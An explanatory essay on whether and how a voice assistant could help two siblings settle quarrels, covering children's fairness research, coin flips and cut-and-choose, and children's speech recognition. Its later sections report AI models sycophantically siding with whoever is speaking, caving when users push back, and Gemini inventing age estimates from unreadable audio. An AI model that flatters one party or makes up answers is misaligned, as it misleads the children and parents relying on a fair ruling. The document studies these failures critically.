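An assistant that won't choose between Maya and Leo can still offer them a way to decide, such as a coin flip. This helps only if both children accept the result, and a six-year-old and a nine-year-old may have different ideas about what makes a result fair.

If Maya and Leo each get fifteen minutes with the tablet, most people would call the outcome fair because the shares are equal. Psychologists call this outcome fairness, or distributive justice. If a coin flip instead gives Leo the whole half hour, the shares are as unequal as they could be, but each child had the same chance of winning. Procedural fairness, or procedural justice, concerns how people reach a decision, whatever the resulting shares.

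Adults care about both the outcome and the process. *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others* (Dunham, Durkin and Tyler, 2018) describes a survey of defendants at a Chicago traffic court. Judges often dismissed cases without a hearing, and many of those defendants left unhappy even though they had won. Tyler, who ran the survey, thinks the process seemed arbitrary to them.

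Researchers have mostly studied children's sense of fairness through staged games with sweets or stickers. Adults ran the games, the other players were usually strangers or puppets rather than siblings, and no AI took part. The results are a reasonable guide to what children accept at different ages, but a child may react differently to a smart speaker during a real quarrel.

### Getting less and getting more

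Children start to refuse a share smaller than someone else's several years before they start to refuse a larger one. Researchers call a dislike of unequal shares in either direction "inequity aversion."

Blake and McAuliffe (2011), in *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, recruited 178 pairs of children aged four to eight in parks in and around Boston. The children in each pair didn't know each other. An adult put sweets on two trays, and one child chose between two handles. Pulling the green handle gave each child the sweets on their own tray. Pulling the red one dropped all the sweets into a covered bowl, and nobody got any.

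In 86 pairs, the child in charge received six offers of one sweet for themselves and four for the other player. In the other 92 pairs, the child in charge was offered four and the other player one. Every child in charge also received six equal offers, which showed how often children pulled the red handle for other reasons, such as disliking a flavour. The table shows how many rejected the unequal offers more often than the equal ones.

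| Age | Rejected getting less | Rejected getting more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 of 22 | 0 of 21 |
| 5 | 15 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| 6 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 17 |
| 7 | 14 of 14 | 8 of 20 |
| 8 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 13 |

A child loses more by rejecting four sweets than by rejecting one, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. In a practice round, four- to six-year-olds also accepted an offer of one sweet for themselves and none for the other child. By contrast, several eight-year-olds gave up all 24 sweets from their six unequal offers. One child explained, "Sometimes I had more and I wanted it to be fair."

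Parents and other people were watching, so the eight-year-olds may partly have wanted to look fair. This is less of a problem for predicting how children behave at home, where the other child is usually watching too.

In *Egalitarianism in young children* (2008), Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach had 229 Swiss children aged three to eight choose how to divide sweets with a partner they never met. In one game, a child could keep two sweets or give one to the partner. When the partner came from the child's own playschool, kindergarten or school, 8.7% of three- and four-year-olds gave one away, compared with 22% of five- and six-year-olds and 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds.

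In the other two games, the child got one sweet whatever they chose. When the choice was whether the partner got one sweet or none, 78% of the oldest group chose one each. But when the partner could have had one or two, 80% still chose one each. Many of them seem to have cared more about equality than generosity.

It is hard to tell how growing up with siblings affects what children accept as fair. Fehr and colleagues found that children without siblings were 28% more likely to share than children with siblings, and that youngest children were less willing to share than children with younger siblings. Blake and McAuliffe found that having siblings made no difference.

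Leo, who is six, will probably object if Maya gets twenty minutes and he gets ten, but he is less likely to object if he gets the twenty. An assistant should therefore ask both children whether a split is fair, and give little weight to a yes from the one who gets more.

What children accept as fair also depends on who does the dividing. In *The Development of Inequity Aversion*, Shaw, Choshen-Hillel and Caruso (2016) tested 501 children and found that seven- and eight-year-olds were more willing than four- to six-year-olds to leave themselves with the smaller share, but no more willing to give themselves the bigger one. If Maya offers Leo the longer turn, she may think that is fair when she is the one deciding.

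### Effort and need

Equal shares can seem unfair if one child did all the work. *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others* cites research in which three-year-olds shared less with someone who had left to do something else instead of helping. It also describes a study in which four- and five-year-olds punished people who benefited without contributing.

Yet Live Science's *No Fair! Kids and Adults View Fairness Differently* reports an experiment, apparently in Norway, in which almost all the fifth graders favoured equal shares, while most of the older teenagers thought shares should depend on merit. These findings may not conflict, since a ten-year-old can resent a sister who refused to help tidy up and still think that two people who both helped deserve the same reward, even if one picked up more toys.

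Children seem to start giving weight to need at about age seven. In *Perspective taking as a mechanism for children's developing preferences for equitable distributions*, children decided how to give stickers to two recipients, one of whom already had more. Seven- and eight-year-olds preferred to even up the totals, but three- to six-year-olds did not.

The researchers then asked other three- to six-year-olds to answer on behalf of one of the recipients. Of those who answered for the recipient with one sticker, 64% chose to even up the totals, compared with 46% of those who answered for the recipient with three. An assistant could ask Leo what he would want if he were Maya, without saying who should get more, and at his age this might help a little.

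### Fairness in different societies

Children in Boston and Switzerland are not representative of children everywhere. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) repeated the handle game with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less than the other player, but at different ages: by four to six in the United States and Canada, and only by about ten in a Maya community in Mexico.

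Children in only three countries, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to reject getting more than another child. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain the result there, although Blake and colleagues say there could be other reasons.

In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied 413 children aged 5 to 13 and asked other children and adults in each community what was right. In middle childhood, children's behaviour moved towards the standards of their own community. According to Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development*, children in the Shuar communities of Amazonian Ecuador focused on avoiding waste. Throwing away sweets to keep things equal would seem foolish to children and adults there.

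Children also object to unfairness that doesn't affect them. Rakoczy, Kaufmann and Lohse (2016) found that three- and five-year-olds protested when someone else got an unfair share. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 535 children studied, aged 5 to 15, gave up their own rewards to stop selfish sharing between others. A third sibling who overhears the assistant's suggestion may therefore object if it seems unfair.

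An assistant sold in many countries shouldn't treat an equal split as the only fair answer. Some families let the eldest go first or give the guest the biggest slice, and parents should be able to tell the assistant if theirs does.

### Wheels and coins

Five-year-olds often accept a smaller share if they had a fair chance of a bigger one. Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2015), in *Procedural justice in children*, gave 32 groups of three five-year-olds three packages of rewards of different sizes and a wheel of fortune to decide who got which. Half the groups had a fair wheel, which gave each child an equal chance of each package, while the rest had an unfair one.

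Children with the fair wheel mostly accepted both the wheel and what they got. Those with the unfair wheel often changed the rules, and afterwards told an interviewer that the wheel was unfair. The experimenter was out of the room while they played, so this study is one of the closer matches to children sorting something out by themselves at home.

Older children will even create inequality if the method is fair. In *Fairness as partiality aversion*, Shaw and Olson (2014) ran three experiments in which children aged five to eight decided what to do with something that only one of two other children could have. In the first, they preferred a fair wheel, which gave both recipients an equal chance, to a wheel that favoured one of them. In the other two, they preferred the fair wheel to throwing the item away, even though throwing it away would have kept the recipients equal. When the only wheel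 was biased, they preferred to throw the item away. Dunham and colleagues add that this last preference came from the older children, while the younger ones had no clear preference.

Shaw and Olson concluded that children may care more about avoiding favouritism than avoiding inequality. If so, Leo might accept "The coin came up Maya" more easily than "I think it should be Maya", although he loses the tablet either way.

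Dunham and colleagues ran a similar test with 108 children aged four to eight. They used a coin with a red side and a blue side, because young children may not understand why a wheel is random or how someone could rig it. Each child watched six practice flips, then decided what should happen to an extra sticker. The younger half averaged just under six years old, and the older half about seven and a half.

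When the sticker could go to one of two strangers, almost all the children preferred flipping a coin to choosing who got it. When they could have kept the sticker themselves, 83% of the older half still chose to flip for it, compared with 60% of the younger half. When the alternative was to throw away a sticker they might have won, 80% of the younger half chose the coin, but only 62% of the older half did. The older children therefore had no clear preference between a fair gamble and keeping things equal, which partly contradicts Shaw and Olson.

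### When a fair coin seems unfair

Children can reject a result even when the procedure was fair. In *Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions When Judging the Fairness of Inequality*, Stowe, Peretz-Lange and Blake (2022) showed 130 children aged three to eight a coin flip that gave one child six stickers and another child one sticker. Some saw a fair coin, with a different colour on each side, and others saw a coin with the same colour on both sides, which fixed the result in advance. The children in both groups rated what had happened from "really bad" to "really good".

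Children of all ages rated the fair coin higher than the fixed one. Until about age five, they thought even the fixed coin was acceptable. But half of the seven- and eight-year-olds rated the fair coin's result as "really bad" or "not ok".

These children judged a gap of five stickers, whereas those in Dunham and colleagues' experiment gambled over a single sticker. That difference may well explain why the older children were much less happy with the coin flip, although none of these experiments compared a small gap with a big one. Older children who expected the loser to be sadder thought the result was less fair. Stowe and colleagues point out that adults object similarly to rationing scarce medical treatment by lottery.

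This is a good reason to keep the stakes of a coin flip small. Maya and Leo could each have the tablet for fifteen minutes and flip only for who goes first. If they flipped for the whole weekend and Maya lost, she might be right to complain even if nobody had cheated.

### Being asked before losing

Children may also accept a result more easily if someone asks them first. In *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions* (2018), Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello had 160 children, half aged three and half aged five, play with two puppets, a pig and a cow. Each group had to choose between two stickers for everyone and an unequal split that gave one puppet three, the other two and the child one. The puppets always chose the unequal split.

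The game had four versions. The puppets ignored the child, asked for the child's opinion and overruled it, did the same but explained that one of the puppets had a birthday, or gave that reason and also asked the child to agree.

Three- and five-year-olds both protested less when the puppets asked them to agree than when the puppets only gave a reason. But three-year-olds protested more when the puppets asked for their opinion and overruled it than when the puppets ignored them. Five-year-olds protested about equally in those two cases. Only five-year-olds complained about the procedure, such as by saying "You didn't ask me!"

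Some of the children who agreed did so reluctantly. The researchers suggest that they may have felt no longer entitled to object once they had said yes. In interviews afterwards, whether children called the game "okay" or "unfair" did not clearly depend on how the puppets had treated them. Being asked may therefore make children protest less without making them feel fairly treated. An assistant that is good at getting a small child to say yes could also talk the child into a bad deal.

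The benefit of having a say may be more genuine for older children. The same researchers describe a 1977 experiment by Robert Folger in which ten-year-old boys worked for a reward that another boy, their "manager", then divided. When the split was unequal, boys who had been able to tell the manager what they wanted were more satisfied than boys who hadn't.

The assistant should ask Maya and Leo whether they agree to a coin flip before the coin is flipped. If Leo says he doesn't, the assistant should suggest another way to decide.

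### Children who rig the wheel

Children who know what is fair don't always choose it. *Development of Children's Procedural Fairness and Its Internal Mechanisms* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which three- to five-year-olds could tell whether a procedure was fair. Four- to six-year-olds still preferred unfair procedures that favoured them, and children did not reject these until they were about eight.

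Children also favour their own side. In *Procedural (in)justice in children*, Olivier, McCall and colleagues (2022) put 72 children aged six to eight into a yellow group or a green group at a science museum in northern England. The children then chose from seven spinners, ranging from all yellow to all green, to decide whether a yellow child or a green child they didn't know would get a sticker. The middle spinner was fair.

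Overall, the children chose spinners that favoured their own colour, although the seven- and eight-year-olds mostly chose fair ones. In a second study, children aged six to eight again favoured their own group, slightly more when they chose in private.

Children who will rig a spinner for a colour they have only just been given may well do it for a brother or a best friend. In the Swiss experiment, 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds shared with a child from their own school, but only 12% with a child from another. When Leo's friend Noah visits, the assistant shouldn't let the three children vote on a rule for the tablet, because Maya and Leo could outvote Noah.

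Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2019), in *Preschoolers consider (absent) others when choosing a distribution procedure*, found that three- and five-year-olds chose a fair wheel to decide the shares more often when the result affected other children, even if those children weren't there. This was not true when they chose the shares directly. Young children may find it easier to be fair about how to decide than about who gets what.

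### Procedures an assistant can run

An assistant can flip a coin, have children take turns or guide a cut-and-choose division without judging anyone. It needs to know who is taking part and what they are dividing. The children should agree to the method before they start, and they could choose it themselves. Grueneisen and Tomasello (2019) found that children playing a game had fewer conflicts when they followed rules they had made than when they had no rule, and concluded that children can reduce conflict this way by at least age eight.

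A coin flip is best for small things that nobody can share, such as who goes first. The assistant might say, "Heads, Leo goes first. Tails, Maya does. You swap after fifteen minutes. Is that OK with both of you?" But a run of luck can look like favouritism. If the children flip every school day, the same child will win all five flips about one week in sixteen.

Alternating turns avoids this. The assistant only has to remember who went first last time. If the family can't agree on whether Maya's homework counted as a turn, they can flip a coin today and alternate starting tomorrow.

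Children can also take turns choosing from a pile, though the one who picks first has an advantage. Suppose Maya and Leo both value four toy animals at 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If they alternate and Maya goes first, she gets 6 points and Leo gets 4. If Leo instead picks second and third and Maya picks last, they get 5 points each.

In the third method, one child cuts and the other chooses. It works well when the children want different things. Maya could divide the half hour into the first twelve minutes and the last eighteen, because an early dinner might cut the second turn short, and then let Leo pick. She has a reason to divide it carefully, since she gets whatever he leaves.

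### Cutting a cake

Suppose two children, Mia and Ben, are sharing a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Each values the whole cake at 100 points. Mia prefers chocolate, so she values the chocolate half at 70 and the vanilla half at 30. Ben likes both equally, so he values each half at 50.

Mia cuts, and she wants two pieces that are each worth 50 points to her. One piece can be five sevenths of the chocolate, because 70 × 5/7 = 50. The other is then the remaining chocolate, worth 20 to her, and all the vanilla, worth 30.

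| Piece | Worth to Mia | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Five sevenths of the chocolate | 50 | about 36 |
| The rest of the chocolate and all the vanilla | 50 | about 64 |

Ben takes the second piece. Each child has at least half the cake by their own scoring, and neither prefers the other's piece. This works whatever the children's tastes are. The child who cuts can always make two pieces they value equally, and at least one of the two must be worth 50 or more to the child who chooses.

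Mia only has to move the knife until she would be happy with either piece. She doesn't need to work out five sevenths, and the assistant doesn't need to know what either child likes.

One role can still be better than the other. If Mia knows Ben's tastes, she can cut off almost all the chocolate, leaving only a thin strip with the vanilla. Ben would take the vanilla piece, worth just over 50 points to him, and Mia would get nearly 70 points of chocolate. But if she is wrong about his tastes and he takes the chocolate, she gets little more than 30. The children can flip a coin to decide who cuts.

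Ben's piece in the original division is also almost two thirds of the cake. Mia said she would be happy with either, but she may change her mind when she sees how much is on his plate. A child who mainly cares about size may prefer two pieces that each have half the chocolate and half the vanilla, even though this gives Ben 50 points instead of 64.

### When a procedure can't settle it

All three methods assume that the children have an equal claim. If the tablet is Maya's birthday present, a coin flip gives Leo an even chance of winning something that belongs to her. It also rewards him for starting the argument. The assistant should ask whose tablet it is before it offers a coin flip, and if the children disagree about that, they need a parent to settle it.

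Neither a coin flip nor Kids Court can establish who knocked over Leo's tower. The assistant could suggest that the children rebuild it together. It could also ask whether someone knocked it over by accident, because children and adults in all five societies that Amir and colleagues studied strongly agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes.

A coin flip is also a poor way to settle a dispute when one child has a greater need, and older children seem to know this. Dunham and colleagues asked the children in their experiment what to do with a spare sticker when one child they didn't know had two and another had one. In the older half of the group, 87.9% gave it to the child with one instead of flipping, compared with 58% in the younger half. If Maya has to finish homework on the tablet by tomorrow and Leo wants to play, she may need to go first, and a parent can make up Leo's time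 later.

Some children agree to a coin flip and then reject the result when they lose. If Leo, who is six, loses a flip for the tablet and objects, the assistant can remind him what he agreed to, but it shouldn't flip again, because one extra flip soon leads to requests for more. If he still refuses to accept the result, he should ask his father. Having agreed beforehand may make him less likely to protest, but at his age he may still protest when he doesn't get the tablet.

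The last problem is that children can't see a smart speaker flip a coin. In the coin experiments, children saw both sides of the coin and watched it land, but Stowe and colleagues still had to exclude 14 who failed questions about the coins, 12 of whom were three or four. If a speaker just says "tails", a young child can't tell whether the result was random or chosen. Whether children trust a machine to be impartial is a separate question. The result may not be random either, because a language model that makes up an answer instead of using a random number generator may favour heads. Leo can also keep asking until he wins if Maya is out of the room.

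The assistant can solve most of this by telling the children to find a real coin. One flips it and the other calls heads or tails while it is in the air. If they can't find one, the assistant can count to three and have each child hold out one or two fingers. Leo wins if the total is odd and Maya wins if it is even, and both can check the total.

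## Whether an assistant can judge from what it hears

An assistant can suggest a coin flip without knowing what happened, but it needs to know to make a fair ruling. If Leo tells the speaker that Maya knocked over his tower, the assistant has to hear his words correctly, identify which child is talking, find out what it missed, and weigh the story without favouring the person who told it. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the wrong verdict.

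Most of the evidence on how well an assistant hears comes from children, very few of whom were arguing, while almost all the evidence on how well it judges comes from adults.

### Which words it catches

Older smart speakers transcribed most of what children said correctly but often failed to answer it. For *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?* (2019), Lovato, Piper and Wartella lent 18 families with a child aged five or six a Google Home Mini for about two weeks. The speaker transcribed 89% of those children's questions correctly but fully answered only 50%. It partly answered another 8%, missed the point of 14% and declined to answer 22%. The questions it declined included "When is a good time to play?", which asks for advice, and "What the heck is that?", which nobody could answer without seeing what the child was looking at.

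*Examining voice assistants in the context of children's speech* (Kim, Druga and colleagues, 2022) tested an Amazon Echo Dot on recordings of 28 children aged five to ten saying set phrases such as "Call nana". The device got every word right in 20% of the phrases from five-year-olds and 78% of those from ten-year-olds. When the children talked directly and freely to a smart speaker, the average was 84%, with no clear difference by age. They could choose their own words and try again when the speaker misunderstood, so an assistant may understand a child's complaint better than the set-phrase test suggests.

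Even when the researchers reread children's requests aloud until the Echo transcribed them perfectly, it responded appropriately only about half the time.

Families don't always try again after a failed exchange. Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, followed nine German families, with 11 children aged 6 to 11, through their first five weeks with an Echo Dot. For every 100 requests, the families abandoned about 11 failed exchanges and repaired only two. These figures include the parents' requests, and an angry child is unlikely to be more patient.

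All three studies used devices from before companies put language models into their speakers. The finding that speakers answer only half of children's questions is probably out of date, because a current assistant will answer a question such as when would be a good time to play. But it still has to recognise the child's words, and recent measurements of how accurately assistants do this vary greatly.

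Speech recognition systems trained on adults do substantially worse with children, according to the review of earlier studies in *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. In recordings of children talking with adults, *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found markedly higher error rates for the children. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) tested several systems on two sets of recordings of Dutch children, and the lowest error rate was 5.46% on one set and 70.37% on the other. For Arabic-speaking children, *Arabic Little STT* (2025) found that even the best version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had an error rate of 66%.

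Recordings made in everyday life are closer to what an assistant would hear during a quarrel in the kitchen. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a system with an error rate of 18% for children aged three to five and 12% for adults, but reports that background noise and distance from the microphone remain serious problems.

At an error rate of 15%, a 20-word complaint would contain about three mistakes. Most would be harmless, but mishearing "didn't" as "did" would turn Maya's "I didn't push him" into a confession.

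Older smart speakers usually said so when they failed to understand, but a language model may answer anyway. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) discovered this by accident, as they report in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*. They were asking Google's Gemini to estimate children's ages from recordings, including some made by Kim and colleagues. A software fault turned each recording into an unreadable string of characters, but Gemini still gave an age for 70 of the 84 clips of scripted speech. It described children aged five to ten as having mature adult voices, and its average estimate was about 37.

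An assistant that can't make out Leo's complaint might likewise respond to one he never made. The simplest protection is for the assistant to repeat what it heard before doing anything else: "You said Maya knocked over your tower. Is that right?"

### Whose voice it hears

A smart speaker normally responds to whoever says its name, so it tends to hear only one child. In the families Lovato and colleagues studied, recordings rarely contained more than one user. Unless the assistant asks to hear from the other child, it will probably get only one side of the dispute.

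If both children do talk, the assistant has to work out who said what. This task, called diarization, is still unreliable with children. *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) tested it on recordings of autistic children with adults. The error rate was between the 26.4% and 34.6% that earlier researchers had found in similar recordings, even though it excluded overlapping speech. The rate counts speech that the system missed, detected where there was none, or attributed to the wrong person. *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization Across Lifespan* (2026) found that systems trained only on adults generalized poorly to other age groups.

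Siblings are probably harder to tell apart than a child and an adult because their voices are more alike, but none of these studies measured that. Lovato and colleagues trained each family's speaker to recognise one child, but it mislabelled or failed to identify that child so often that the researchers had to listen to every question themselves.

Newer systems may recognise individual voices better, but an assistant that hasn't learned the children's voices can't count on Maya sounding older. With the recording fault fixed, Gemini's estimates for the five- to ten-year-olds were wrong by an average of 1.5 years. Stewart and colleagues point out that guessing seven for every child would have been wrong by only 1.1 years on average.

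Children who are quarrelling also talk over each other. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested whether systems could detect two people talking at once, though not specifically children. One of the best systems detected 78.5% of the overlapping speech in clean recordings and 53% in noisy ones. An OpenAI transcription tool that labels speakers detected 0.1% in the clean recordings. Such a tool would treat two children shouting at once as one person talking, and could easily attribute Maya's threat to Leo.

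The assistant can avoid much of this by asking the children to speak one at a time and calling on them by name. Maya could still answer when the assistant calls on Leo, but Leo would probably object.

### What never reaches the microphone

The tower fell before anyone spoke to the assistant. Even if the assistant had been recording, it would have heard only a crash, which sounds the same whether Maya kicked the tower or Leo put one block too many on top. A device with a camera might have seen more, if the camera had been pointed at the tower.

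The assistant also doesn't know what led up to the crash. Maya may have asked Leo to build somewhere else, or Leo may have wrecked something of hers that morning. A parent who was out of the room wouldn't know this either, but would know the children and could look at the floor.

Some assistants also lose the child's tone of voice. According to Stewart and colleagues, until about 2024 voice products built on language models generally turned speech into text and passed only the text to the model, and many still do. "Stop it" then looks the same whether the child is sobbing or being tickled. A model that processes sound directly could use the tone, but nobody seems to have tested how well such a model can tell a frightened child from a child in a noisy game.

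This is an especially good reason to ask whether anyone is hurt before asking who started it.

### How often models side with the person asking

Even if the assistant catches every word, it has heard only Leo's version, and it may sycophantically agree with him because he is the one talking to it.

The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each model had to decide for or against the writer, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases, about the same rate as a coin flip.

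The models also often endorsed people's actions in two other sets of text. The first contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Human advisers had endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of these cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The second contained 6,560 statements about actions that could harm someone, such as lying or forging a signature. The models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a clear position.

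The Reddit users who voted also heard only one side, but they could blame the writer because the post included the damaging details. A six-year-old may leave those details out, and then even a judge with no wish to please him could reach the wrong verdict. In the Reddit test, models often sided with the writer despite what the writer admitted, so the test probably understates the problem when the account is slanted.

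The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Current models may do better.

### What agreement did to adults in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States, whose average age was 38. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

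Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing their behaviour. The table compares people who received agreement with those who received disagreement.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
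| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real past conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, which are the closest of the three to a child's complaint. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label clearly affected these two ratings. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who had received disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

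The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. But people rated these replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that people considered the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were "right" and instead excused them in neutral-sounding language.

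These experiments compared two extremes and included no balanced reply, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. When the researchers looked at "neutral" replies, they found that people often took them as support. If the same is true of children, Leo may hear "I can't say who is right" as a yes, whereas "I haven't heard from Maya yet" is harder to misread.

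The human comparison is also open to question. Simanaitis (2026), a blogger, quotes a critic named Meng, who argued in Science that people are likely to be sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues replied that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI for advice, editing and neutral opinions. Meng's point is fair, since many friends would also have taken the writer's side. But Leo already has friends who will take his side, and a child who asks a machine for a ruling presumably wants something closer to a referee.

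No children took part. A six-year-old might be easier to convince than an adult, or might have forgotten the whole thing by dinner.

### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real use. The company examined a million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model graded Claude's replies on whether it was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

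By this measure, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, where a common failure was to agree outright that the other person was wrong after hearing only the user's account. The 25% can't be compared with the 51% from Reddit, because Cheng and colleagues chose only cases in which the crowd had blamed the writer.

Claude did worse when users argued with it. The rate was 18% when they pushed back and 9% when they didn't, and they pushed back most often in conversations about relationships. Young children often argue when they are refused something. If Leo says "But it's not fair!" five times, an assistant that at first declined to blame Maya may end up blaming her.

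Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training its next models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. This was a demanding test, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said already. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. But many things change between versions, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training contributed.

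The company also used its own model to grade its own product, although staff checked a small number of the grades by hand. Claude's users are supposed to be adults, and these conversations were typed, so the results don't show what an assistant would say to a child speaking to it at home.

A simpler fix may be to tell the assistant to begin its answer with "wait a minute", which Stanford reports made a model more critical. But an assistant that always contradicts the speaker is no fairer than one that always agrees. If Leo is right about the tower, the assistant should not doubt him just because he is the one speaking.

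### Too strict about small differences

Language models can also judge harshly when nobody is asking for their support. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had models and 1,017 adults watch one player divide 30 points with another. Each observer had 10 points and could either accept the division or give up a set number of points, from zero to nine, to wipe out everything the divider had kept.

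People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models behaved almost as if every division were either equal or unfair. Their rate of punishment jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and stayed high through 20:10. The price also affected their decisions less than it affected people's.

The four models tested, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved somewhat more like people. The game also left out nearly everything that matters in a family. Still, the result suggests checking whether an assistant treats every inequality as an injustice. If Maya has had the tablet for sixteen minutes and Leo for fourteen, a sensible parent would probably tell them to move on. An assistant that makes this mistake could start a new quarrel over those two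 minutes, especially if it is also inclined to agree with Leo.

### No test with two children

Researchers have begun to build safety tests for AI that talks to children, but the main recent one doesn't seem to cover disputes between children. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) introduced KIDBench, a test for ages 7 to 11 with 500 basic questions in ten categories, including family and friends, moral reasoning, and aggression and bullying. In one example, a child has praised a friend's funny-looking drawing and asks whether it is all right to lie to make someone happy.

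Each question comes from one child. In the longer tests, a language model plays a single child who asks follow-up questions. An automatic judge scores the answers on qualities such as emotional support, suitable language and moral guidance, but it doesn't separately score fairness to a child who isn't there. A kind, simple reply that wrongly took Leo's side might score quite well.

The benchmark is still useful for some of what an assistant needs to do. Every model scored better when its instructions said that it was talking to a child aged 7 to 11, so parents have a reason to set up a child's profile properly. On questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, only 31% of the 65 answers explicitly directed the child to an adult who was not implicated. Arif and colleagues review other child-safety tests, on subjects such as grooming, manipulation and emotional dependency, but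 mention none about settling quarrels.

### One quarrel told three ways

Suppose Leo built his tower on top of Maya's drawing. She pulled the paper out, the tower fell, and he tore the drawing. Each child could tell the truth and still leave out half of what happened.

| Who is talking | What the assistant hears | An answer it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Leo alone | "Maya knocked over my tower on purpose. Tell her she's mean." | "That's annoying when you've worked hard on it. I haven't heard from Maya, so I can't say whose fault it was. What happened just before it fell?" |
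| Maya alone | "Leo ripped up my drawing. He's such a baby." | "It's horrible to have your drawing ripped. I haven't heard from Leo, so I don't know the whole story. What happened just before he ripped it?" |
| Both, taking turns | Leo says Maya pulled the paper out from under his tower. Maya says she had asked him twice to move it, and then he tore her drawing. Leo says she only asked once. | "You agree that the tower was on Maya's drawing, that Maya pulled it out and that Leo tore it. You don't agree about how many times she asked, and I can't tell. You've each lost something you made. What would help put that right?" |

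The first two answers are nearly the same, although the complaints differ. Each child gets some sympathy and a question about the missing part of the story, but no verdict to repeat to the other. A sycophantic assistant would have told Leo that Maya was unkind and told Maya that Leo was out of control. Both children could then have said that the assistant was on their side.

When both children speak, the assistant can also state what they agree on and remind them of any family rule against breaking other people's things. It still can't say who is more to blame, because that depends on whether Maya meant to knock the tower down, whether Leo knew the drawing was under it, and how much warning he had. Kids Court would have reached a verdict here from keywords, and this assistant has no better evidence on those points.

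Agreement between the children doesn't prove that something happened. A younger child may go along with an older one's story because he is confused, tired or scared of her. If Leo suddenly agrees with everything Maya says, the assistant should not treat the matter as settled, and it may be time to fetch their father.

Parents can test their own assistant by describing a quarrel like this as Leo would, then starting a new conversation and describing it as Maya would. Repeating this a few times helps, since a language model may answer differently each time. If the assistant sides with Leo when it hears his version and with Maya when it hears hers, it is ruling for whoever asked.

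## How much weight children give to an assistant's word

A smart speaker's ruling, fair or unfair, has little effect if the children ignore it. If it says it is Leo's turn and Maya keeps the tablet, the dispute continues as before. But if both children treat the speaker as an authority, its answer can override whatever Maya was about to say, and perhaps what their father says when he comes downstairs.

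A child may ask an assistant a question without believing its answer, or believe the answer and still refuse to give up a disputed tablet. Researchers have mostly studied whom children ask and whom they believe, using questions unrelated to quarrels.

### A parent or ChatGPT

The Swedish experiment that let children choose between ChatGPT and a parent is the most useful of these studies, because the human was someone the child loved rather than a stranger. According to SmarterArticles, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues ran it in 2025 with 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child could talk to a parent by phone in a nearby room or to ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad. For each of 21 questions, the child chose which of the two would answer. The researchers muted the microphones between turns so that parents didn't know when their child had chosen ChatGPT instead.

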